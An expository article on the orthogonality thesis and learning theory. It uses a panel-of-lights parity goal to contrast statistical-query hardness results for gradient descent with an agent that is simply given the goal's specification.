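# Learning a goal from examples versus receiving a goal as a specification

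## Background: final goals, training and the orthogonality thesis

An artificial intelligence system can acquire a goal in two ways. Engineers can show it many cases, each marked right or wrong, and adjust it until its judgments match the marks. Or someone can state the goal, in a sentence or in code, and leave the system to work out what the statement requires. The difference matters in a dispute over the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. Theorists have proved that the usual training method cannot learn certain rules from marked cases, and some readers take those proofs to mean that a trained AI could never have the corresponding goals.

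### A goal as a function

Take a panel of 100 lights, each either on or off, and choose 50 of them. The goal is that an odd number of the chosen lights be on. The other 50 lights make no difference. Write xᵢ = 1 if light i is on and xᵢ = 0 if it is off, and let S stand for the set of chosen lights. The goal is then a function U that takes a state of the whole panel and returns a verdict:

U(x) = 1 if the sum of xᵢ over all i in S is odd, and U(x) = 0 otherwise.

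Computer scientists call this kind of rule a parity function. If 23 of the chosen lights are on, U returns 1, and if any one of those 23 is switched off, U returns 0. The panel has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and exactly half of them satisfy the goal. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 lights out of 100, so the example covers about 10²⁹ goals of the same form. Looking at the panel doesn't reveal which of them a person has in mind.

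Most of the example goals in the literature on the orthogonality thesis are pointless. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which named the thesis, Bostrom imagined machines that count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate decimals of pi forever, or fill the future with paperclips. It is also standard in this literature to score outcomes with a function. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky describes an agent as something that steers towards outcomes with a high score on some function U, whatever U may be.

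A function of the lights becomes a goal only when an agent pursues it. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong offers an informal test, by which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine therefore has the goal of turning on an odd number of the chosen lights if it leaves an odd number on whatever the starting pattern.

Armstrong's test is loose, since an attendant paid by the hour to keep the count odd would also pass it. The attendant's final goal, the thing pursued for its own sake, is presumably something else, and the lights are an instrumental goal, a means to it. An agent with the lights as its final goal would have other instrumental goals, such as learning which switch works which light, keeping the power on, and stopping visitors from touching the panel. Bostrom argued that a few instrumental goals, including staying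 in existence and keeping one's present final goals intact, serve almost any final goal. He compared them to filing a tax return, which many people do though hardly anyone has a drive to do it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) applies these terms to language models, placing the goal that the user formulates at the top and treating the model's instrumental goals as stepping stones towards it.

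### Training by gradient descent

The old way to give a machine a function like U was to write it in code. Armstrong points out that if a programmer gives an AI its utility function (the function whose score it tries to maximize) as a piece of code, the orthogonality thesis becomes trivial, because the programmer could replace that function with another. He adds that neural networks have no such clearly separate part. The leading developers now build neural networks, using a method called deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says that in deep learning a model learns from examples, whereas older software followed hand-written instructions.

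A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The network takes numbers as input, uses the weights to scale and combine them from layer to layer, and outputs an answer. To train a network on the lights, an engineer would prepare labelled examples, perhaps a million random patterns of the panel each paired with a 1 or 0, without specifying which lights count. Here U is the target function, the rule that assigns the right label to every case and that training is meant to recover.

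The network begins with random weights, so its first guesses are worthless. It takes in a batch of patterns and returns for each one a number between 0 and 1. The training program compares these numbers with the labels and computes the average error, for instance the average of the squared differences. It then works out the gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast the average error would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves every weight a small step the other way. In symbols,

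w ← w − η∇L(w),

where w stands for all the weights, L for the average error and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times, and the procedure goes by the name of gradient descent.

Nobody tells the network the rule, and the labels affect its weights only through the average error. Theorists have proved, under conditions that cover realistic training, that this error carries too little information for the network to learn the parity of 50 unknown lights. Even a network that did learn it would only classify patterns correctly. Building a machine that changes the lights would take further work.

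Language models are trained by the same procedure, on a vast scale and in stages. In pre-training, the examples are passages of text, and the label for each is the next word or piece of a word, so nobody has to write the labels by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training includes more training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and receives a reward or a penalty based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on a check of whether the answer is correct. Post-training also works by changing the model's weights.

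### Language-model agents at the end of 2026

After training, people use the model by writing to it, and its weights do not change while it answers. Before answering, many current models write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that breaks a problem into steps. Developers also wrap the model in software called scaffolding, which gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The result is a language-model agent, a system that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps towards a stated task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the goals of such agents as "often specified by users in natural language".

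A user could also give the agent the goal in text instead of through the million labelled patterns. A user who wanted an odd number of the chosen lights on would type that sentence, paste in the list of 50 and connect the agent to the switches. Together, the sentence and the list are a specification, a text from which a reader can work out whether any state of the panel meets the goal. The model's training on labelled data happened earlier and need not have involved this panel.

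These agents are capable enough for the comparison to matter. The nonprofit METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a human expert would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November 2026. According to Faisal's account of that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months.

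The models fall short of people, however, on open-ended work that calls for judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the group's standard for its employees. The lights goal is at the easy end of this range, since anyone with the list can check the result by counting.

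### Bostrom's thesis and its provisos

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He claims that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, which he distinguished from rationality in any richer sense. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a flawless planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom argued similarly that even if anyone who fully grasped the moral facts would have to act on them, a machine might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

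He attached several provisos. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have a very complicated goal, because complicated goals require memory. An agent may only count as having a goal if the goal plays a part in its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An agent that can rewrite itself may also change over time. For example, a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

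The lights goal easily meets the memory proviso, since a record of which lights count takes 100 bits, or thirteen bytes. The proviso about decisions is harder to meet, because that record is a goal only if something in the machine acts on it.

Bostrom also wrote in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. He noted that this does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. He set that difficulty aside as a separate problem, the value-loading problem.

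Armstrong writes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and cannot survive a change in it. He also rules out goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to store or twenty years to consult. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of "feasible complexity" and does not refer to their intelligence, such as having an odd number of lights.

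### Four claims called orthogonality

Since 2012, writers have used "orthogonality" for at least four different claims, and an argument against one may not weaken the others.

Bostrom's own version of the orthogonality thesis is a claim about possibility: for nearly any final goal, there could be an intelligent agent that has it. Armstrong shows how little this claim requires by listing what someone who denies it must believe about some goal G. They must believe that no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist, and that a human society that badly wanted to design one would fail even with a million years and huge resources. They must also believe that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly capable system to follow G, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce such a system. Armstrong finds these beliefs extraordinarily strong, but concedes that his arguments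 make the thesis more likely, without proving it, for agents that people could actually build.

Yudkowsky's strong form is the further claim that pursuing a goal U for its own sake is no harder than finding actions that score well on U. He supports this by imagining agents who do the same work for pay. He mentions goals that are hopeless for any agent, such as one that concerns a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe and another that requires the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd. But he holds that an agent with a tractable goal need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature. The goal for the lights is tractable in this sense, since anyone who knows S can count the chosen lights that are on and, if the number is even, flip one.

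Yudkowsky accepts that some kinds of machine cannot have every goal. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design whose goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. He also says it would count against the strong form of the thesis if it were especially hard for an agent to *keep* pursuing U, or to build successors that pursue it.

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that for any goal somebody could build an intelligent agent that pursues it, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. In the example of the lights, a workshop could in principle build 10²⁹ machines, each wired for a different selection of 50 lights. Every goal would then have its agent, but no machine could change its goal, so this would be orthogonality only in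 design. A single machine that takes the list of lights as input could pursue any of these goals, which would be orthogonality at runtime.

Runtime orthogonality is easy to achieve in a system whose world model, planner and reward function are separate parts, because an engineer can replace the reward function and keep the rest. Many trained systems lack this structure, and Millidge argues that full flexibility is too demanding to be the normal outcome. When a reader objected that the original thesis had always been about design, he agreed and tentatively suggested another name, "well factoredness". Another reader proposed a middle position, that language models can take up any goal that is plausible given their training text, or roughly any goal a human might have. This is a guess from a comment thread, but it describes current systems better than either extreme does.

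The remaining claim is a forecast about which goals training will produce in real systems. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, separates "logical" from "empirical" orthogonality. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but disputes that realistic training, self-modification and competition would produce one. It argues instead that selection favours systems that value intelligence itself. The essay lists observations that would count against this view, such as capable models keeping their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes, but it reports no experiments.

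In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson takes a similar view. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis because education has tended to improve people's goals along with their abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* questions the thesis on biological grounds, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence has values built into it. Both arguments rest on creatures whose minds and motives evolved together, and it is unclear how far they apply to a network trained by gradient descent.

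Bostrom made a forecast of this kind in passing when he wrote that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The forecast is logically independent of his orthogonality thesis. Language models, which are trained on human writing, have since made the forecast look doubtful.

Gradient descent provably cannot learn certain functions from labelled examples with feasible resources. One example is whether the number of lights switched on is odd or even in a hidden subset of 50 out of 100 lights. According to the learnability objection, engineers make today's capable systems with gradient descent, so there are goals that no such system could come to hold, and intelligence and final goals therefore do not vary independently. The reply is that the proofs apply to a learner that must infer a hidden function from labels, but a user can tell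 a language-model agent its goal in words, and the agent can compute what the goal requires.

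## What statistical query bounds prove about learning from labelled data

The proofs behind the learnability objection come from computational learning theory, the study of what a learner can infer from data and how much data and computation it needs. They start with Kearns's 1998 paper, *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, which examines which learning methods still work when some of the labels are wrong. Kearns concluded that these are the methods that rely on the overall statistics of a large sample and ignore the particulars of single cases. To make this precise, he described a learner that never sees individual examples.

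### Learning from averages

Instead of examples, the learner has access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the data. The learner submits a statistical query, which consists of a function q and a tolerance t. The function takes a pattern x and its label y and returns a number between −1 and 1. The oracle returns the average of q over the data, written E[q(x, y)], with an error of at most t:

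|reply − E[q(x, y)]| ≤ t.

In the panel-of-lights example, a learner might ask how often light 7 is on while the label is 1, with a tolerance of 1/10,000. If the true figure is 25 per cent, the oracle may return anything from 24.99 to 25.01 per cent, including the value that helps the learner least. The learner may send many queries and choose each one after seeing earlier replies, but it can never ask for the label of a particular pattern. Theorists still use this definition almost unchanged, for example in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026).

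Anyone with enough labelled examples can simulate the oracle by averaging q over a sample. According to Reyzin's survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), simulating a reply with tolerance t takes on the order of 1/t² examples, or about a hundred million for a tolerance of 1/10,000. Kearns counted a learner as efficient only if its running time and 1/t both grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

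Kearns proved that if an algorithm can learn a class of functions efficiently from statistical queries, then an algorithm can also learn that class from examples with random label errors, even when almost half the labels are wrong. He also found that practically every class then known to be learnable from clean examples was learnable from statistical queries. The notable exception was parity functions, which include the lights goal.

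### Why one query excludes so few goals

The proof is simpler if the label is +1 when an even number of the chosen lights are on and −1 when the number is odd. In terms of the goal U, the label for a set S of chosen lights is

χ_S(x) = 1 − 2U(x).

There are 2¹⁰⁰ of these functions, one for each set of lights of any size. Suppose also that the patterns are uniformly random, as if someone had tossed a fair coin for each light.

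Now take two different sets, S and T. The product χ_S(x)·χ_T(x) is +1 where the two rules agree and −1 where they disagree. Lights that belong to both sets cancel out, so the product depends only on the lights that belong to exactly one of them. Pick one such light and pair each pattern with the pattern that differs from it in that light alone. The product has opposite signs on the two members of every pair, so its average over all patterns is exactly zero:

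E[χ_S(x)·χ_T(x)] = 0 whenever S ≠ T.

Parity functions are therefore uncorrelated with each other. A guess with 49 of the 50 lights right agrees with the true rule on half of all patterns, no more than a guess with none right. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner cannot tell from the accuracy of its guess which lights it has right unless it has the whole set right.

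The next step is to find the part of a query that depends on the target. Any q splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies it:

q(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)·y,

where a(x) is half the sum of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. The average of a(x) is the same whichever lights count. Everything the query can reveal about S is in the correlation c_S = E[b(x)·χ_S(x)].

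These correlations cannot all be large. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, the cross terms vanish when one expands the following square:

0 ≤ E[(b − Σ c_S χ_S)²] = E[b²] − Σ c_S².

Since b lies between −1 and 1, E[b²] is at most 1, and so is the sum of the squared correlations. If more than 1/t² candidates had a correlation larger than t in absolute value, their squares would add up to more than 1. One query of tolerance t can therefore distinguish at most 1/t² candidates from labels set by coin tosses. For every other candidate, the oracle may return the average of a(x), which carries no information about the target.

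For 100 lights and a tolerance of 1/10,000, each query excludes at most 10⁸ of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates, so working through them all takes about 10²² queries. A learner that knows that exactly 50 lights count starts with about 10²⁹ candidates and still needs about 10²¹ queries, which would take over 30,000 years at a billion queries per second. The general theorem in Reyzin's survey, which also covers functions that are only nearly uncorrelated, gives a minimum of about 6 × 10²¹ queries for the full set of candidates.

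A learner that settles for a rough answer gains little. The same inequality applies to its final guess, so any fixed guess can match at most 10,000 of the candidates on more than 50.5 per cent of patterns. To beat a coin toss by even half a percentage point, the learner must have ruled out nearly all the other candidates or been very lucky.

Kearns's worst-case result is that every efficient learner fails on some parity, which doesn't establish how common the hard parities are. Boix-Adserà analysed random targets in *Average-case statistical query algorithms*, and the count above shows why hard parities are typical. After a trillion queries, a learner facing a random parity of 100 lights has less than one chance in ten billion of having received a single reply that depended on the target.

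### Gradients as queries

Gradient descent never submits a query in so many words. But suppose a network with weights w returns the number f_w(x) for the pattern x, and training reduces the average of ½(f_w(x) − y)². The slope of that average with respect to a single weight w_j is

∂L/∂w_j = E[(f_w(x) − y) · ∂f_w(x)/∂w_j].

The gradient for each weight is an average, over the data, of a quantity computed from one pattern and its label, so it is a statistical query, up to a change of scale. The label affects the gradient only through the label's correlation with a fixed function of the pattern. Each weight needs one query per step, so Boix-Adserà counts a training run as the number of weights times the number of steps. A network with a trillion weights trained for a million steps makes 10¹⁸ queries. With gradients scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 1/10,000, these queries exclude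 fewer than one in ten thousand of the 2¹⁰⁰ candidates.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) reached the same conclusion without an oracle. They held the network's weights fixed, let the target vary over all parities of n bits, and showed that the variance of the gradient is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For 100 lights, changing the target typically changes the gradient by only about G/10¹⁵. The bound holds for every architecture, however deep or wide the network is. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) concludes more generally that when the gradient hardly varies with the target, the outcome of training is unlikely to depend on the target. Its definition of gradient-based learning includes Adam and the other common refinements of gradient descent.

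Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this by training networks on randomly chosen parities. The networks had one hidden layer, ten times as wide as the input and large enough to represent any parity of that input. Accuracy fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. There are only about a billion parities of 30 bits, so learning became difficult well before the number of possible parities was astronomical.

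Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for continuous rather than on-off inputs. The target functions take a weighted sum of the inputs and pass it through a repeating wave. If the inputs follow a smooth distribution such as a bell curve, the gradient again contains almost no information about which weights define the target. The error surface is nearly flat everywhere except close to the solution.

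### What the bound assumes

The calculation for the lights rests on four assumptions:

- The target is a random member of a large class of functions that are uncorrelated with one another.
- The learner does not choose the inputs, and they are uniformly random.
- The learner receives only averages, and these are slightly imprecise.
- The learner has no other clue to the target.

The counting argument gives only a weak bound when the class is small. If only 3 of the 100 lights mattered, there would be 161,700 candidates, few enough for ordinary training to find the right one. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including small transformers (the architecture behind language models), on parities of 2 to 4 bits hidden among up to 30. Each kind solved every problem in at least a fifth of the random trials, given a suitable step size and, for a few of the designs, large enough batches.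 The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the input length, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits, which is close to the best that the statistical query bound allows. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for most of the run and then rose abruptly, although the weights had been moving steadily towards the solution.

In the extreme case, the class contains a single known function, which Shamir notes one can always "learn" by returning it and ignoring the data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem, which relies on the relevant bits being chosen at random and does not imply that the problem is hard for someone who knows them.

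The assumption about inputs matters just as much. A learner that controlled the switches could turn on one light at a time and look at the label, which is odd exactly when that light is one of the chosen 50. A hundred tests would identify the whole set. A learner without control of the switches could also succeed if the data were less evenly mixed. Suppose each light is on only 1 per cent of the time. When a chosen light is on, the count of chosen lights is odd in about 69 per cent of cases, because usually few of the others are on. When a light outside the set is on, the figure is about 32 per cent. On uniform data both figures are 50 per cent. One query per light, with the same tolerance of 1/10,000, easily detects the difference between 69 and 32 per cent, so 100 statistical queries are enough instead of 10²¹.

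Further clues, such as the worked intermediate steps of the calculation, give a network far more to learn from than a final label does. The most direct clue is the thirteen-byte record of which lights count.

### Recovering the lights from single examples

The remaining assumption is that the learner sees only averages. A learner that can look at individual examples finds the chosen lights almost at once, using a method taught in a first course on linear algebra.

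Let sᵢ be 1 if light i is among the chosen and 0 if not. These 100 numbers are the unknowns. Each labelled example provides one equation about them,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = U(x) (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means that only whether the sum is odd or even matters. Suppose that one pattern has just lights 3, 8 and 20 on, with the label 1, while another has just lights 3 and 8 on, with the label 0. Adding the two equations cancels s₃ and s₈ and leaves s₂₀ = 1, so light 20 is one of the chosen. Real random patterns have about 50 lights on, but the principle is the same. Gaussian elimination does this systematically, using one equation to remove s₁ from all the others, another to remove s₂, and so on until each unknown stands alone.

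The method needs at least 100 examples, plus a few more because some equations may follow from others. With 120 random examples, the chance that the answer is still ambiguous is below one in a million. Each of the 100 rounds of cancellation combines up to about a hundred equations of a hundred terms each. That makes about a million elementary steps in total, which a laptop completes in well under a second. By comparison, answering a single statistical query at a tolerance of 1/10,000 means averaging over about a hundred million examples. Any 120 of those examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the lights if the learner could look at them directly.

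Parity is therefore an easy problem that becomes hard when the learner is restricted to statistical queries. By contrast, on standard assumptions, no efficient learner of any kind can recover certain cryptographic functions from examples.

Gaussian elimination, however, is unreliable when some labels are wrong. If one label in twenty is wrong, an equation formed by adding fifty others is correct only about 50.3 per cent of the time. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) presents the best-known early improvement on brute force for noisy labels, an algorithm whose running time is only slightly less than exponential. Reyzin wrote in 2020 that most researchers believed no efficient algorithm existed for the noisy problem, and that cryptographers had proposed encryption schemes based on variants of it. Any argument that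 no method could learn the lights goal from labels must therefore assume that the labels contain errors, whereas the statistical query bound holds even for perfect labels.

### Small batches and contrived networks

In practice, a training program averages over a batch, which can be as small as one example, rather than over all possible data. Abbe and Sandon (2020) showed in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that this makes a great difference in principle.

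The first result is negative and concerns gradient descent on full averages. It covers any network whose size grows as a power of n, any starting weights, and fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, with a tiny amount of random noise in each update. For large enough n, such training fails to learn random parities with an accuracy above ½ + 2^(−n/10). The noise can be exponentially small, and the same amount in the labels would not disrupt Gaussian elimination. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with n and guarantees little for a panel of n = 100 lights, where 2^(n/10) is only 1,024 steps. For 1,000 lights, it is about 10³⁰.

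Abbe and Sandon's other main theorem is a positive result. For anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities, there is a network of moderate size that learns it just as well by gradient descent on one example at a time. They chose the network's starting weights so that some parts carry out a computation and cannot be changed by training, while other parts serve as memory, with each gradient step writing a chosen value into a chosen weight. Training then runs the learning algorithm, which could be Gaussian elimination for parities. The starting weights depend on the algorithm and not on the target, so they don't contain the answer. Abbe and Sandon explain the difference between the two theorems by noting that single-example training has access to the details of each sample, whereas a full average mixes the samples together.

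Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that whether a learner can recover individual examples from batch averages depends on the size of the batch relative to the precision of the gradient. In a batch of 1,000 examples, each example shifts an average by 1/1,000. If the arithmetic is precise enough to register a shift that small, the learner can convert an average back into an exact count, such as the number of examples in the batch with light 1 on and light 2 off. It can then add conditions until only one example in the batch meets them and read that example in full, including its label, as a learner that sees individual cases can.

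"On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning" proves that if the batch size b and the rounding error ρ satisfy bρ < 1/8, some network trained by gradient descent can imitate any learner that works from examples. If bρ² exceeds a constant times a logarithmic factor, gradient descent can learn only what statistical queries can. With a rounding error of 1/10,000 on gradients between −1 and 1, the first condition covers batches of up to 1,249 examples, and the second requires batches of hundreds of millions or more, depending on the constants. The theorems don't settle what gradient descent can learn with batch sizes in between.

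The unqualified claim that gradient descent cannot learn parities is therefore false. Many real training runs use batches far too small for the statistical query bound to apply directly. But nobody trains networks from starting weights that encode a hand-built computer, and networks that start from ordinary random weights fail on parities in experiments. Theorists have had to study particular networks and starting weights to explain that failure.

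### Starting weights and a single fixed parity

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) studies parities that involve all of the bits or all but a few. A panel of 100 lights has only one parity that involves every light and only 100 that leave out a single light. A learner using statistical queries could check these candidates one by one, so the counting argument is no obstacle to learning them. Whether an ordinary network learns them depends on its starting weights.

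The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. When each hidden weight starts at random as either +1 or −1, a network of moderate size learns these nearly full parities to perfect accuracy in a moderate number of steps. When the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve, as is common in practice, gradient descent with a little noise does no better than guessing unless the number of steps grows faster than any power of the number of bits. The same is true for every parity that involves at least half the bits, including the lights goal.

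Arithmetic explains the difference. Each light counts as +1 if it is off and −1 if it is on. If all the weights are +1 or −1, the weighted sum over 100 lights equals 100 minus twice the number of places where weight and light disagree. Whether the number of disagreements is odd or even determines the panel's parity, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. Every hidden unit therefore starts with a sum that contains the answer, and training only has to combine the units' outputs. Weights drawn from a bell curve obscure this information. The researchers proved that, for the parity of all the bits, training still succeeds if the random disturbances to the +1 and −1 weights are no larger than a constant divided by the number of bits, and that it fails if they exceed some fixed size. They left the range in between to future work and regard the success of the +1 and −1 weights as a special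 case.

No such help is available for parities of half the bits, like the lights goal. If the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow with the panel, there are a huge number of candidate parities, and Abbe and Sandon's result already rules out learning them by training with large batches and limited precision.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) went further by proving a bound for any single parity fixed in advance. The bound applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, trained by gradient descent with small random disturbances. For the network's output to have more than an exponentially small correlation with the labels, the number of training steps must grow exponentially with the number of bits the parity depends on.

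Shoshani and Shamir's proof examines the gradient for the weights of one hidden unit. The gradient's size depends on how strongly the chosen parity correlates with whether the unit is on, which happens when a random weighted sum of the inputs is positive. They proved that, for random weights without an added constant, the average square of this correlation is below 6e^(−k/4), where k is the number of relevant bits. For 50 lights, this bound is about 0.00002. When the gradients are this weak, the random disturbances dominate and the weights move essentially at random.

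No statistical query bound could establish this result, because such a bound applies to every learner that uses statistical queries. If there is only one possible target, one of those learners outputs the right function without making any queries, so the bound on the number of queries is zero. A fixed target can therefore be hard only for a particular kind of network, with a particular starting point and training procedure. Shoshani and Shamir accept that restriction and in return remove two weaknesses they identify in Kearns's bound. The first is that his oracle's errors may be adversarial, whereas the disturbances in their result are ordinary random noise. The second is that his theorem guarantees only that some parity is hard for each learner, which cannot explain why networks in practice fail on the same few parities that everyone tries.

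The constants in the theorem are loose. For 50 chosen lights, it guarantees nothing after about 14 steps of training, so the evidence for a panel of this size still comes from the experiments, such as the networks that stalled at 30 bits.

In all these cases, the obstacle is getting from the starting weights to the right ones by training. Shoshani and Shamir show that a network with one more hidden unit than there are relevant bits, or 51 units for the lights goal, can compute the parity correctly on every pattern. Anyone with the list of chosen lights could set the right weights by hand.

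## What it means to receive a goal as a specification

Someone who has the list of chosen lights doesn't need to search through 10²⁹ candidates. Write the list as 100 bits, with a 1 for each chosen light, and call it s. This s is a specification of the goal. To use it, an agent needs an evaluator, a procedure that takes a specification and a case and returns the verdict. For the lights, the evaluator is the earlier function U with the list as an extra input:

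U(s, x) = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ (mod 2).

The terms with sᵢ = 0 drop out, leaving 50 bits, and summing them takes 49 additions modulo 2. The same short program works for every list, so a machine that runs it can switch goals whenever someone gives it a different s.

In the proofs about statistical queries, someone fixes s and withholds it. What remains is a function of the panel alone,

f_S(x) = U(s, x),

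and the learner knows f_S only through its verdicts. It has to find s, or some other program that gives the same verdicts. An agent that has s only has to do the sum.

The labels can contain as much information as the list. Singling out one of 10²⁹ sets takes 97 bits, and 120 labelled random patterns are almost always enough to determine the set by Gaussian elimination. A learner with those patterns and an agent with the list both have enough information to settle every verdict. They differ in how much computation remains, which is infeasible for a learner that can use only statistical queries.

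### Telling a machine and teaching it

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker. People would improve its behaviour by describing its situation to it and stating "what is wanted from it". The program would store sentences in a formal language, draw immediate conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusion that was a command. For example, given sentences about which lights to count, which are on and how many should be on, it might deduce that it should flip light 3.

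McCarthy contrasted this with letting a machine try out behaviours encoded in, for example, a network of artificial nerve cells. He argued that interesting behaviours are extremely rare in such an encoding, and that a small change at a high level of abstraction has no simple counterpart there. In the lights example, replacing light 7 with light 8 in the list changes two bits of s but reverses the verdict on half of all panels, those where exactly one of the two lights is on. If a network had somehow learned the old rule from labels, an engineer would have no reason to expect that editing two weights could produce the same effect.

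He based the project on the principle that a program can learn something only if it is first "capable of being told it". Taken literally, this is too strong, because networks now recognise faces in photographs even though nobody could have told them how to do it.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) addressed skills of that sort and founded much of the theory behind the learnability objection. Valiant counted a program as learned if the machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. He gave the example of recognising a table, which people do easily without being able to say what algorithm they use. His learner receives randomly drawn examples of a concept and can also query whether a particular case falls under it.

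Valiant had to prevent the teacher from secretly giving the learner the program. A teacher who could choose the examples and their order could agree on a code with the learner, in which one pattern of lights means 0 and another means 1, and then spell out s in a hundred examples. The learner would then be receiving a specification in the form of examples. Valiant therefore had the examples drawn at random. His negative results, like those about statistical queries, apply only if the learner isn't given the rule in some other way.

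He also wrote that many familiar ways of learning, including being told, are hybrids of programming and learning without programming. A language-model agent that receives the lights goal in a prompt fits this description well. The model learned to read a list and to count from a vast number of examples, without anyone programming it to do so. Those abilities together make up the evaluator U, and the user supplies only s.

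### Where the specification is kept

A goal can have an exact specification that the agent never receives. For a trained model, it matters whether the specification is with the people or programs that judge the model's behaviour, in the model's weights, or in its context, which is the text it reads while it works.

Suppose an engineer uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to operate the panel, and writes the reward function in code. The code contains the list of 50 lights, counts how many of them are on, and returns 1 if the number is odd. After each attempt, the training program runs this code and uses the result to adjust the agent's weights. The agent's input is the state of the panel and does not include the list. The training program therefore contains a specification of the goal, but the agent never receives it. For the agent, rewards are outputs of a hidden function, just as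 labels are.

Code that defines a goal gives the agent a full specification only in some designs. Armstrong's remark that a programmer can simply replace an AI's utility function concerns a machine that uses the function whenever it makes a decision. In reinforcement learning, the training program uses the function, and the finished agent can run without it.

An agent in training has an advantage over a learner with random examples because it chooses which switches to press. If it remembers the rewards from earlier attempts, it could test the lights one at a time and work out the list. It would still be inferring the list from verdicts, but much more easily. An agent with access to the engineer's files could also read the list in the reward code, which would put the specification in its context.

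Written rules for human or automated judges raise the same issue. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that earlier safety training methods used the developers' written specifications only to generate training labels. The model had to infer the intended behaviour from those labels, which OpenAI blames for some of the failures of such training. OpenAI instead trained the model on reasoning that cites the rules, which puts their text into the weights.

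A model that has the list of lights in its weights can recall it without a prompt, as it might recall a poem, but it still has to apply the list to calculate the parity of those lights. The hand-built network with 51 hidden units differs because its weights calculate the parity directly.

A specification in the context is the easiest to change, because the user can replace one list with another without changing the weights. In Millidge's terms, this makes orthogonality at runtime possible, whereas changing a list in the weights requires more training. A developer can also put the specification in several places at once, and the versions may not match. If the reward code has light 7 and the prompt has light 8 by mistake, the two goals conflict on half of all panels.

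### Four goals compared

A goal may be hard to learn from examples but easy to compute from a description, and a goal that is easy to describe may be impossible to achieve. The table compares four goals in these respects.

| Goal | Learning the rule from labelled examples | Computing a verdict from the description | Achieving the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the chosen lights are on | Easy, even with statistical queries | Easy | Easy |
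| An odd number of the chosen lights are on | Infeasible with statistical queries, easy with Gaussian elimination | Easy | Easy |
| The panel's state, encrypted with a secret key, begins with a 1 | Infeasible by any method, if the cipher is secure | Easy with the key | Easy with the key |
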